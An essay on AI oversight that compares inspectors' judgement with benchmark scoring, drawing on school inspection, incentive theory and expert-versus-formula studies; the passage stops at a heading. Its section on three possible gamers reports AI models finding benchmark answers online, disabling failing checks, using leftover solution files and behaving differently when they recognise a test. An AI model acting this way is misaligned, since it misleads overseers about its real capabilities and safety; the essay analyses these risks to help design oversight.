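# Inspectors' Holistic Judgement and Metric Scoring in the Oversight of AI

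## What inspectors and scores do, and what gaming means

Oversight of artificial intelligence means checking what an AI system can do, and how safely it does it, before and after people rely on it. Much of this checking uses benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a dataset paired with a scoring metric, which in practice means a fixed set of tasks and a rule that turns a model's answers into a number. Schools, hospitals and power stations face tests of this kind too, but trained inspectors also visit them and judge what they find. AI regulators could send inspectors as well. The question is whether an inspector's judgement would be harder than a score for the companies and systems under examination to game.

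Much now depends on benchmark scores. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) observes that AI developers use coding test scores to promote new models, and other companies use them to choose which tools to buy. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that a place near the top of a leaderboard also affects academic reputation and investors' decisions. Companies reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to top a single benchmark, according to *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025). Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that raising a score is expensive, but that the field has a much clearer idea of how to do it than of how to build a meaningful test. Developers therefore have a reason to raise their scores whether or not their models improve, though this doesn't make the scores false.

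### The terms

A holistic judgement is an overall verdict that a trained person reaches by weighing varied evidence, without a fixed formula. For example, a school inspector might sit in on lessons, look through exercise books and talk to pupils, then conclude that the teaching is good. Metric scoring computes the verdict from set measurements by a fixed rule. For its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, for example, Artificial Analysis runs nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, and combines the results into one Intelligence Index.

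Gaming is improving the verdict without improving what the verdict is meant to reflect. Hussain (2011), in *School inspections*, gives two examples. A school can raise its average test score by keeping weaker pupils out of the test, and teachers whose target is the number of pupils reaching a set level can concentrate on those near the borderline at the expense of the rest. Schools can also game inspections through window dressing, which means changing what inspectors see during their visit, for example by putting the best teachers in their path for two days. The line between gaming and honest effort can blur, since a pupil drilled on past papers may also learn some mathematics. The difference is whether the gain shows up anywhere other than in the verdict.

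Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people are rewarded for it. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, trace the law to the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. In one of their examples, programmers judged by lines of code write long, repetitive code. Gaming is something people do, whereas Goodhart's law describes what happens to the measure, which can lose its value even if nobody means to cheat. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates a market in which AI providers decide where to invest and customers choose among them partly by published scores. A gap opens between a provider's score and its customers' satisfaction when the benchmark weights abilities differently than customers do and providers also learn from experience that money spent on the benchmark raises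 scores faster than money spent on customers. Because this result follows from rules built into the simulation, it shows that ordinary learning is enough to produce the gap, but not how often real markets meet both conditions.

Reliability is how closely repeated or independent assessments of the same thing agree, such as two inspectors' ratings of the same lesson. Validity is how well an assessment reflects what its makers want to assess. Desai and colleagues found a likely failure of validity in BBQ-accuracy, a benchmark for social bias. Its ranking of 53 models was closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests, so a high score may mostly reflect good reasoning. BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias benchmark that developers report when they release a commercial model. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks,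 warns that a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading when validity is low.

Gaming undermines validity but can leave reliability intact. A model that has memorised the answers to a test gets the same high mark every time it takes the test. Agreement between two inspectors, or between two runs of a benchmark, is therefore not evidence that the result is hard to game.

### An inspection and a benchmark run, step by step

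Ofsted, the body that inspects schools in England, visits each state-funded school about once every four years. It has changed its framework several times. Its *School inspection operating guide for inspectors* (2026) and *Inspection information for state-funded schools* (2026) describe the procedure in force since 7 September 2026. Some inspectors are His Majesty's Inspectors (HMI), whom Ofsted employs directly. Others are part-time contractors, some of whom currently work in schools.

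After reviewing material such as the school's last report and a summary of its data, the lead inspector usually telephones the school between 9.30 and 10 on a Monday morning. In a longer call later that day, the inspector and the headteacher discuss the school's circumstances, strengths and weaknesses, and plan the first day's timetable. The visit can begin the next morning. Ofsted can also inspect without notice, in which case the school receives a call about 15 minutes before the inspectors arrive.

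A full inspection normally takes two days. On the first day, inspectors check the school's record of background checks on staff and then begin "learning walks", in which they visit lessons, usually with a school leader, look at pupils' work and ask the pupils about it. They also examine in detail the experience of about six or more pupils who are disadvantaged, have special educational needs or face some other barrier, chosen from a list the school supplies. They interview leaders and governors, meet a randomly chosen group of staff, and read survey answers from parents, staff and pupils. The school must let them talk to pupils with no other adult present. Several times over the two days, inspectors tell the school's leaders what they have found so far, and leaders who think it untypical can point them to further evidence.

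Inspectors decide the grades at a meeting at the end of the second day, which the school's leaders may attend. Ofsted no longer gives a school one overall grade. Each area of its work, such as achievement or behaviour and attendance, gets one of five grades, from "urgent improvement" to "exceptional", and safeguarding is either "met" or "not met". To grade an area, inspectors ask whether the school reaches all the expected standards. If it does, they ask whether it also reaches all the strong standards, and if so, whether there is clear evidence of exceptional practice. Missing one standard rules out the grade, though minor inconsistencies do not. Inspectors therefore use judgement to decide whether mixed evidence shows that the school has reached each standard, and then follow a rule to get from those decisions to a grade. Ofsted tells inspectors that the toolkit of standards "is not a checklist",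 which is plainly true of how they gather evidence but less obviously true of how they grade.

Ofsted then checks the grades for consistency and in most cases sends the school a draft report card within 18 working days. The school has five working days to comment. Ofsted normally publishes the final version five working days after the school receives it.

An AI benchmark run has similar stages. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the American standards agency NIST, divides the work into setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, describes the steps in more detail. The evaluator names the ability to be tested, picks a benchmark, and then fixes the wording of the prompts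 and the model's settings. Those choices affect the score, so the evaluator tries them out on one part of the test items and keeps a separate part, typically 20 to 30 per cent, for the reported result. The evaluator does some small trial runs and then the full run, ideally with several attempts at each item. Software grades the answers, either by comparing them with a key or by having another language model apply a marking scheme. A rule, often a simple average, turns the grades into a score. The evaluator should also keep full logs, read some of the transcripts for errors and cheating, and report how uncertain the score is.

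Desai and colleagues tested 53 models on up to 1,000 items from each of 56 benchmarks, with instructions such as "Respond only with a number" where the software needed an answer it could match. Nobody in such a run asks a new question to follow up an odd reply. People still write the items and the marking scheme, and they should check the automatic grader against human graders. But NAAIMES warns that deciding to automate draws evaluators towards whatever a machine can score, and NIST concedes that automated benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives".

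### Four separate choices

Set side by side, the two procedures differ in at least four ways, and "inspector or metric" bundles all four into one.

| Choice | Ofsted inspection | Public AI benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Who gathers the evidence | Trained people on site, who can pursue what they notice | Software that puts the same items to every model |
| Whether a person or a formula combines it | Inspectors decide whether the school reaches each standard; a short rule turns the decisions into grades | A formula |
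| How much of the criteria is known beforehand | All the standards, but not which pupils and staff inspectors will pick | The scoring rule, and often the items and answers |
| Whether the timing is known | Usually a day's notice, sometimes 15 minutes | The developer can run the test whenever it likes |

These choices can be made separately. An inspector can fill in a form that a formula then scores. A benchmark that keeps its questions private, which NAAIMES suggests as a protection against models that have trained on them, is still metric scoring. Inspectors also use metrics. *The strengths and limitations of using quantitative data to inform school inspections* (2024) describes the statistics that Ofsted's inspectors receive before a visit, from examination results to staff turnover. Such data put every school on the same scale and should make inspectors more consistent. But if examination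 results weigh heavily in the verdict, schools have more reason to teach to the test, and any gaming of the results also distorts the inspectors' judgement.

Most studies test only one of the four choices, so hardly any single result settles whether to use an inspector or a score. Psychologists who compare experts with formulas usually give both the same file of information, so their results concern how to combine evidence and leave open who should collect it. A regulator might do best to send people to look and then use a formula to weigh what they report. Trials of unannounced visits vary the timing. If surprise exposes more faults, that is a reason to use it with either method, since a regulator can run a test unannounced as easily as a visit. Theoretical work on hidden criteria varies what the examined party knows, and its conclusions can apply to a secret scoring formula as well as to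 an inspector with unpredictable priorities.

### Three possible gamers

The people who might game the verdict on a school are chiefly its head and teachers. With an AI system, the company, the training process and the model itself might each do so.

Of the possible gamers, the company is most like a school. Gasser and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed the car's performance during it. An AI developer could similarly build a model that behaves differently when tested. A milder option is to choose which model to test on each benchmark. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the company used different models for different benchmarks when it reported results for Llama 4. A company can also try to change the test itself. In the formal model of *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026),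 firms invest in genuine quality and in benchmark-specific optimisation, and can also put effort into shifting a benchmark's weights towards their own strengths. The return on that effort rises with the stakes attached to the score. Evidence from schools and hospitals applies best to companies, because people in both settings know that they are being examined and could lose by it.

Training can inflate a benchmark score without anyone intending it. Training adjusts a model's internal parameters so that it does better on some target. If the target includes tasks resembling a benchmark, training will strengthen anything that raises the score, including habits that are useless elsewhere. OpenAI disclosed, as Gasser and colleagues recall, that several standard benchmarks had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data. The closest equivalent in a school is teaching to the test, but a teacher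 has to know the test and decide to teach to it. Inspection is also vulnerable, since a developer that trained a model on inspectors' verdicts would be training it to please inspectors.

The model can game a test while taking it. NAAIMES lists models that search for a benchmark's answers online, disable the checks that their code is failing, or find a solution file that someone left in the test environment. Models may also show evaluation awareness, meaning that they recognise when they are being tested, and may then behave differently. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The comparison with schools is weaker here because teachers know when inspectors are in the building, whereas a model has to infer it from what it is shown. For a model, the realism of the examination may therefore matter more than the length of notice. This applies both to automated tests and to human examiners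 typing questions.

Gasser and colleagues build on all three gamers to argue that the measurement of AI is "inherently unstable". The competition that shapes the models, they say, also shapes the tests and their use, so evaluations are not independent of what they measure. Anyone who knows the test will optimise for it, as Goodhart saw. In other fields, people have to study the test, devise a response and carry it out, which they do slowly and often reluctantly. With AI, they argue, benchmarks feed directly into what the model learns to optimise, without that delay or resistance. Harder or more secret benchmarks help for a while, then decay too. They conclude that overseers should keep measuring but watch for signs that their measures are decaying, such as benchmark gains that real-world results do not match, and should give every major evaluation framework an expiry date.

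Gasser and colleagues overreach when they write that models absorb the lessons of an evaluation while it is going on, because an ordinary benchmark run does not change a model's parameters. The model adapts later, when the developer trains it again, and a fresh test can still be informative before then. The rest of the reasoning is plausible, though the essay offers only illustrations and does not estimate how quickly tests become less informative. The reasoning also applies to verdicts that are not numbers. Volkswagen's software worked because the car could recognise the test, and it would also have fooled an expert reading the exhaust figures from the same test bench. If companies can learn what a benchmark rewards, they can presumably learn what inspectors like, and whether they learn it more slowly depends partly on how much the inspectors reveal.

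## What incentive theory predicts about hidden and published criteria

Students who don't know which questions will come up have a reason to learn the whole syllabus. Jeremy Bentham made a similar argument in 1830 about selection tests for the civil service, writing that secrecy about a test's content would make "aptitude of equal necessity in relation to every part" of the subject. Bevan and Hood applied the idea to English hospitals in the *British Medical Journal* in 2004, when the National Health Service was scoring hospitals on published lists of indicators and some hospitals were gaming them. They proposed more randomness and less transparency, comparing this to an unseen exam, for which it is "safest" to cover everything.

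Much of the argument depends on that word. Covering the syllabus is safest, but a student willing to gamble might still revise only the easy half. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, quote both arguments and use a mathematical model to work out when they hold. They study opacity, meaning deliberate uncertainty about which criteria will count, or how much.

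### What a published score does to unmeasured work

Their model builds on Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. A principal wants work from an agent but cannot see how the agent divides its effort. In oversight, the principal is the overseer and the agent is whoever faces examination. The agent chooses efforts t = (t₁, …, tₙ) on n tasks. These cost the agent C(t) and bring the principal a benefit B(t). The principal sees only measurements x, which in the simplest version equal t plus random error, and pays a fixed sum β plus a rate αᵢ for each unit measured on task i. The best such contract maximises

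B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα.

The last term is the cost of making the agent's pay depend on luck. It grows with the agent's risk aversion, r, and with the measurement errors, where Σ gives the sizes and correlations of those errors. The agent chooses its own effort, so it works on each task until the cost of one more unit of effort equals the pay it brings.

Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to teachers. Tests measure how well a teacher teaches basic skills (t₁) but cannot measure how well the teacher develops higher-order thinking (t₂). The best rate of reward for test results is then

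α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)].

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more work on each task, and σ₁² is the variance of the error in the test. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task gets harder as the teacher does more of it. C₁₂ measures how much harder one task becomes when the teacher does more of the other. If the tasks compete for the teacher's time, C₁₂ is positive and the best reward for test results falls, and it can fall to zero even if the test is perfectly accurate. If the tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative and the reward should rise. A benchmark is therefore less harmful when the work that raises its score also improves what it doesn't measure.

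In the extreme case, where a teacher can move effort freely between the tasks, any reward for test results draws all of it to basic skills, so a school that needs both does best to pay a flat salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a similar result for a homeowner who can measure a builder's punctuality but not the builder's care. A flat fee is best there even if the builder is indifferent to risk. The proof assumes that people do some work without being rewarded for it, which is reasonable for teachers and builders. That assumption doesn't hold in training, where an AI model would learn nothing from a reward that never varied. So lower stakes might help in overseeing a company, but they don't solve the problem inside training.

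### Random weights

Ederer and colleagues consider an overseer who can measure both of an agent's tasks but, unlike the agent, doesn't know which one the agent finds easier. If task 1 is easier, the agent's cost is ½(e₁ + λe₂)², where e₁ and e₂ are its efforts on the two tasks and λ, which is at least 1, is how many times more costly effort is on the harder task. The agent is equally likely to find task 2 easier, in which case e₁ and e₂ swap places in the formula. The overseer wants balanced effort and receives a benefit of (δ × the smaller effort + the larger effort)/(δ + 1), so a higher δ gives more weight to the neglected task.

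A published linear formula, which gives a fixed number of points for each unit of each result, cannot get both kinds of agent to work on both tasks. An agent that finds A easy will work on B as well only if the overseer rewards B more highly, by exactly the factor λ. But an agent that finds B easy will then work only on B. Letting agents choose between formulas fails too, because each chooses the formula that gives the most points for the task it already finds easy. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published linear formulas can solve this problem.

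Their alternative is to toss a coin. If it lands heads, the agent's pay is α + βx₁ + kβx₂, and if it lands tails, the pay is α + βx₂ + kβx₁, where k is less than 1. α is now the fixed sum and β is the rate for the favoured task. The agent knows both formulas and the odds but has to choose its efforts before the toss. The smaller k is, the more the agent's pay depends on the toss.

Suppose a company has ten units of effort to divide between tasks A and B. Each unit yields 1.1 on A and 1 on B. The overseer will give one task a weight of 0.8 and the other 0.2, and the company doesn't know which task will get the higher weight.

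| Effort | Pay if A has the 0.8 | Pay if B has the 0.8 | Average pay | Average square root of pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 8.8 | 2.2 | 5.5 | 2.22 |
| Half on each | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.25 | 2.29 |

A company that cares only about average pay puts everything on A. A more cautious company might value pay by its square root, so that each extra unit is worth less to it than the one before. This company values the gamble on A no more than a guaranteed 4.95, and it prefers the even split. Its best choice is about 6.1 units on A and 3.9 on B, so opacity reduces the imbalance without removing it. Opacity has this effect only if the weights differ a good deal. If they were 0.55 and 0.45, the cautious company would also put everything on A.

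Ederer and colleagues use a different formula for caution, and with it they can write down the gap between the two efforts:

gap = ln[(λ − k)/(1 − kλ)] ÷ [rβ(1 − k)].

This holds when the agent works on both tasks, which requires k to be below 1/λ. The gap shrinks as the tasks become more alike in cost or the two formulas more different, and doubling the agent's risk aversion r halves it. However, risk-averse agents dislike the coin toss, so the principal has to pay them more to accept it. A regulator pays no wages, but companies would presumably still bear the risk, as uncertainty about whether they will pass.

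Whether opacity is worth this cost depends on the circumstances. If the overseer values balance highly enough, random weights beat every published linear scheme in three limiting cases:

- The agent has only a slight preference between the tasks, so a little uncertainty is enough to even out its effort.
- The agent is very cautious and the measurements are accurate.
- Measurement errors are small or strike both tasks alike. Otherwise, an overseer who weights the tasks unequally loses some of the benefit of averaging the errors out.

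In each case the overseer does almost as well as if it knew which task the agent found easier. Ederer and colleagues also compute the best scheme for intermediate values and find that the same factors favour opacity.

Some published formula works better than hidden criteria if any one of four conditions holds. The first is that the overseer already knows which task is easier, so it can publish weights that correct for this. The second is that the agent finds the tasks equally easy, so equal published weights are enough. The third is that the agent is not cautious enough to work on both tasks. The fourth is that the overseer cares too little about balance (δ no greater than λ), so letting each agent specialise is more efficient.

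### A cautious company and an average-maximising training process

The condition about caution matters most for AI. A company that could lose its licence or main customers over one bad verdict has reason to be cautious, much like a headteacher whose job depends on an inspection. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards, normally adjusts the model to raise its average reward over many attempts. Over those attempts, a coin toss between 0.8 and 0.2 averages 0.5 for each task, and A is still the better choice. This suggests that opacity may restrain a cautious company but not a training process that maximises average reward. This is an inference from the incentive model of Ederer and colleagues, who don't discuss AI.

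The inference has limits. The example assumes that the tenth unit of effort on A yields as much as the first, but in practice the returns to training on one kind of task often diminish. A process that maximises the average will then spread its effort whether or not the weights are secret. Secrecy can also keep a criterion out of training, because a developer that doesn't know about a test cannot build a reward from it. This effect doesn't depend on attitudes to risk.

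Overseers may also be able to get balance without secrecy. Ederer and colleagues compare opacity only with linear formulas. They acknowledge that a more complex published contract could always give the agent the same incentives at lower cost, but argue that it would be hard to describe and understand. Some nonlinear rules are quite simple, however. Ofsted withholds a grade if a school misses any of the standards for it. If pay in the example were the lower of the two results, a company that put everything on A would earn nothing. Its best choice would be about 4.8 units on A and 5.2 on B, whatever its appetite for risk, and using this rule as the reward in a training process would create the same incentive. The overseer must be able to measure both tasks, so the rule does not solve Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem of a task that can't be measured.

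An inspector's discretion can have a similar effect. Ederer and colleagues also consider a principal who chooses the formula after seeing the results. Since the principal would rather pay less, it gives the larger weight to whichever task went worse. They find that this narrows the gap in effort further than a coin toss does and exposes the agent to less risk. In the example, putting all effort into A would then earn 2.2 for certain, so even a company that maximises its average earnings would do better to balance its effort. An inspector who arrives without fixed weights and concentrates on the weakest area acts in much the same way. But the restraint on companies comes from a habit they can predict, and an inspectorate could publish that habit without weakening the restraint.

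*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) gives another reason why publishing the criteria can be better than hiding them. When learning takes a lot of effort, an examiner should concentrate incentives on a few things by telling learners exactly what the test requires. Suppose a test covers one of ten topics and passing is worth 10. If the topic is secret, learning any one of them is worth 1 on average. A student who values the effort of learning each topic at 0.8 will learn all ten, and a student who values it at 2 will learn none. Once the examiner announces the topic, the second student learns at least that one. By the same reasoning, hidden criteria might lead a wealthy AI developer to do more, while a small one might do only what it had to do anyway.

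### The incentives of the judge

A holistic judgement can reward things that no formula captures, even a secret one. This is why many firms add a supervisor's opinion to their measures. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, give the example of Sears, which paid its car mechanics according to the profits from the repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary work, and Sears dropped the scheme in 1992. At Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, workers earn piece rates, but in a typical year half their pay comes from a bonus based on managers' judgements of qualities such as cooperation and dependability.

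In one model of bonus pay, the firm and the worker can both see how much the worker has contributed, but neither could prove it in court. A court can verify only a cruder measure, which responds to useful effort on some days and not on others. If the firm relies on that measure alone, the best bonus is 1/(1 + v) of the full rate, where v is the variance in how strongly the measure responds to effort. When v is 1, the best bonus is half the full rate. The firm can do better by also promising a bonus for the worker's real contribution. But it could then save money by pretending that the work was poor, so workers will believe the promise only if the firm would lose more from the damage to its reputation than it saved.

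A better objective measure can weaken or strengthen promises based on judgement. If the measure becomes nearly perfect, those promises lose their credibility, because a firm that breaks its word can manage comfortably with the measure alone. In other circumstances a better measure makes the promises more credible, because it makes the firm's relationship with the worker more valuable and so gives the firm more to lose by cheating. Baker and colleagues also describe firms that agree on the measure but leave its weight "deliberately vague", so that a manager can discount a number that a worker earned in the wrong way. An inspector does the same when reading a school's examination results sceptically.

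Unlike an employer, an inspectorate saves no money by giving a low grade, so it has less temptation to underrate. But if companies doubt that inspectors will recognise a real improvement, they still have little reason to make one that no metric records.

Judges of performance may be more tempted to overrate than to underrate. Golman and Bhatia (2012), in *Performance Evaluation Inflation and Compression*, model a manager who wants to be accurate but feels worse about rating someone too low than too high. When the evidence is uncertain, this inflates the manager's ratings. Marchegiani (2016) offers another reason for leniency, having found in a laboratory experiment that failing to reward deserving people reduced effort more than rewarding undeserving people did. Lange (2017), in *Supervisors and Performance Management Systems*, found that supervisors at a Scandinavian service firm varied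 widely in how they rated subordinates of similar quality.

Golman and Bhatia's model suggests that a company could game an inspector, though not a formula, by making its evidence hard to interpret. If leniency depends on uncertainty, an inspector who cannot tell whether a safety process works may give it the benefit of the doubt. One remedy is to require the company to supply clear evidence, so that doubt counts against it.

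Favouritism is harder to correct. A head office could check its supervisors' ratings directly, but Topel and Prendergast (1993) warn in *Favoritism in Organizations* that this risks creating "yes men", who learn what their superiors expect to hear and report that. They argue that firms are likely to do better with indirect remedies, such as attaching pay to jobs. An inspectorate runs the same risk if it checks inspectors' verdicts against the view that headquarters already holds. Inspectors would agree with headquarters more often, but the inspectorate would lose the independent information it had sent them to collect.

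### Secret tests for AI developers

These models concern employers and workers. *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues for the 2026 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, applies similar reasoning to benchmarks. In the paper, an evaluator and an AI developer each know about only some of the tasks that matter to society. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to train for anything else. So the evaluator draws one task at random from a secret list and publishes the AI model's score on it.

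The developer in this model is indifferent to risk, so it maximises its average score over all the tasks it thinks the evaluator might have, weighted by likelihood. These can include tasks the evaluator has never thought of, because the developer may overestimate how much the evaluator knows. For example, a company with its own private safety tests might train for them in case the evaluator has something similar. Truong and colleagues prove that society's loss, compared with the best possible model, is at most 4B times the distance between the developer's beliefs and the tasks' real importance. B is the largest difference that the choice of model can make to the score on any one task, and the distance runs from 0 to 1.

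This result differs from that of Ederer and colleagues, for whom opacity fails unless the agent is cautious, because the overseers want different things. Truong and colleagues measure society's interest as an average over tasks, so a developer that maximises the right average does what society needs. Ederer and colleagues' principal wants balance. Truong and colleagues go too far when they write that gaming becomes irrational once the developer cannot predict the tasks. In the earlier example, a developer that thought A and B equally likely would still put everything on A, because that gives an average of 5.5, against 5.25 for an even split. But if A is usefulness to customers and B is refusing to help with weapons, a high average does little to make up for neglecting B. A secret test can make an average-maximising developer consider more tasks, but overseers cannot rely on it to prevent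 weak spots.

The result also depends on what the developer thinks of the evaluator. A developer that thinks the evaluator is unimaginative will train for a short list of obvious tests. Truong and colleagues concede that such beliefs cannot always be measured. They add that private benchmarks can reduce public accountability, since outsiders find it harder to check a test they cannot see.

### Can repeated inspections reveal the criteria?

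An obvious objection to opacity is that the secret will not last. Each inspection reveals something about what inspectors look for, and eventually companies will know. Truong and colleagues model this directly. In each of t rounds, the evaluator scores a model on k tasks and reveals which they were. If there are N possible tasks and the developer starts with accurate beliefs about their importance, society's loss is at most

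4B × kt/(kt + N).

The loss can never be greater than B, so the guarantee is no longer useful once kt reaches a third of N. With 400 possible tasks and eight revealed in each round, that happens in the 17th round. With only one revealed, it takes 134 rounds, but a score based on one task is about eight times as variable as a score based on eight. Reaching this point doesn't prove that gaming has begun, so Truong and colleagues ran a 200-round simulation, with tasks based on the answers of 48 AI systems to the benchmark MMLU-Pro. When the evaluator's mix of tasks stayed the same, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when more tasks were revealed in each round.

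The loss rose and then fell when the evaluator kept adding tasks it had neglected, which in practice it might find through incident reports or audits of its coverage. The faster it corrected itself, the more it could safely reveal. But real evaluators may be slow. HELM, a well-known collection of AI benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, according to Truong and colleagues, while researchers were producing hundreds a year.

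The objection is strong when inspectors' hidden criteria stay the same. A school that Ofsted visits every four years would wait more than 60 years for its 17th inspection, but its head could read 17 published reports in an afternoon. Inspectors who also work in schools bring their knowledge of inspection back to those schools. An AI developer could learn even faster if it could submit successive versions of a model. Companies will probably discover any settled preferences that inspectors don't disclose, and those that can afford to hire former inspectors will discover them first.

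The objection is much weaker against a fresh random choice. In Ederer and colleagues' scheme, the agent knows everything except how the coin will land, and seeing earlier tosses would not help it predict the next. An inspectorate could likewise publish a long list of what it may examine and draw a few items by lot for each visit. Companies could study every past inspection and still not know which items the next one would cover. The drawback is that results would be harder to compare, because two companies inspected in the same month would face different examinations, and one might pass only because the draw missed its weakest area.

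## Experiments comparing expert judgement with formulas

Even an inspectorate with the right incentives can reach the wrong verdicts. Psychologists and sociologists have compared experts' judgements with those of formulas since the 1920s, and their results are the strongest argument for using scores. In a typical study, an expert reads a file about each person and predicts something, such as college grades or success in a job, while a formula combines some or all of the same facts to make its own prediction. The researchers then check both predictions against what happened.

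These studies test how well people combine evidence, which can itself include human impressions. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a scale, published by Wittman in 1941, for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Some of its 30 items were close to plain fact, such as how long the psychosis had lasted, and others were psychiatrists' interpretations of a patient's character. Across five grades of outcome, the scale was right about roughly 81 per cent of 343 patients. The psychiatric staff, who made their predictions at a conference before treatment, were right about 45 per cent. Psychiatrists' impressions evidently contained useful information, but predictions were more accurate when a weighted sum combined the evidence.

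### How often formulas win

The psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, made the question famous. It reviewed about 20 studies, and the formula did at least as well as the experts in all of them, once later critics had corrected a statistical error in one. In a study by Sarbin, counsellors and a formula each predicted college students' first-year grades. The formula used only an aptitude score and school grades. The counsellors had both, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the formula did, and men's grades less well.

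Grove and four co-authors later collected 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to parole violations and bankruptcies, and published the full analysis in 2000. They counted a difference as meaningful if it was at least as large as the gap between 50 and 60 per cent accuracy. The formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the experts were more accurate in eight, and the other 64 showed no meaningful difference. Yet the experts had more information than the formula in most of the studies, and never had less. Grove and Meehl found nothing that the eight exceptions had in common. Experience and professional training made little difference to how accurate experts were compared with the formula, so a regulator can't assume that more senior inspectors would match a formula's accuracy.

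Grove and Meehl suggest counting ties in the formula's favour because it is usually cheaper. Meehl calculated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. The cost argument is weaker for inspection, because much of the expense is in sending people to look, and they would still have to go if a formula used their observations.

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) concentrates on work and education, with 25 samples from 17 studies. It reports accuracy as correlations, where 0 means a prediction is useless and 1 means it is perfect. For job performance, formulas averaged 0.44 and experts 0.28. For grades, formulas averaged 0.58 and experts 0.48. For other academic outcomes, such as finishing a degree, they were almost equal, at 0.47 and 0.46.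 A formula fitted to one group of people usually predicts a little less accurately for another. The strictest correction for this removed the formulas' lead on two of the five outcomes but did not put the experts ahead on any.

### Why crude weights are good enough

A simple formula can do well. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) uses admission to a graduate course in psychology at the University of Oregon as its main example. The admissions committee's ratings of applicants correlated 0.19 with the ratings that teachers later gave the students. Dawes put three facts about each applicant (a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the applicant's college) on a common scale and added them up. The total correlated 0.48 with the teachers' ratings. When Dawes instead estimated the weights statistically from half the students and tested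 them on the rest, the correlation was 0.38.

Adding works because the errors in different measures partly cancel. If each of m measures has a correlation of r with the outcome and c with each of the others, their plain average has a correlation with the outcome of

mr / √[m + m(m − 1)c].

Three weak measures that each correlate 0.3 with the outcome and 0.2 with one another have a correlation of 0.44 with the outcome when added together. The exact weights matter much less than including the right measures and knowing whether a high score on each is a good or bad sign. If X and Y are unrelated measures on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80. Estimating the best weights takes at least 15 or 20 cases with known outcomes for every measure. Overseers of AI have few serious accidents to learn from, so equal weights may be the best they can do. But adding measures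 together won't help if they have little to do with safety.

If an overseer hid the weights by drawing them at random, the score could become less accurate. With two unrelated and equally informative measures, for example, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would give a correlation about a seventh lower than equal weights would. That loss is modest if the uncertainty makes a company work on both measures.

### How one judge varies

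Experts do worse than such simple sums largely because they weigh the same facts differently from case to case. An admissions tutor may let a good interview excuse poor grades for one applicant and not for the next. This inconsistency affects even a judge working alone, so it is separate from disagreement between two inspectors. It would be an advantage if the tutor had good reasons for treating the applicants differently. Researchers can test this by working out the weights that a judge uses on average and applying those same weights to every case. If the judge's departures from the weights improved the judgements, this copy would do worse than the judge.

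The formula nearly always does better than expert judgement. The table gives the correlations between the predictions and the true outcome in the five studies that Dawes compares. The random weights have the correct sign but are otherwise arbitrary.

| Task | Judges | Copies of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling psychosis from neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
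| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Teachers' later ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Formulas with random weights did about as well as the copies of the judges, so the copies' gains came from consistency rather than from the judges' own weights.

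Kuncel and colleagues explain this with the Lens Model, a standard way of analysing judgement. When a judge has no insight beyond the listed facts, the judge's accuracy is the product of three correlations: how well the best formula predicts the outcome, how closely the judge's average weights match that formula, and how consistently the judge applies them. If these are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7, the judge's accuracy is 0.32. A formula that copies the judge's average weights has an accuracy of 0.45 because it applies them with perfect consistency. The model also has a term for insight that the formula misses, but research has usually found this term to be zero or very small.

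Dawes knew of one published exception. Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, using five financial ratios. The officers were right 74 per cent of the time and their copies 72 per cent. Goldberg reanalysed the data after correcting for some highly skewed ratios, and most of the copies were then more accurate than their officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone was right 80 per cent of the time, more often than 31 of the 43 officers.

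### When the people judged can respond

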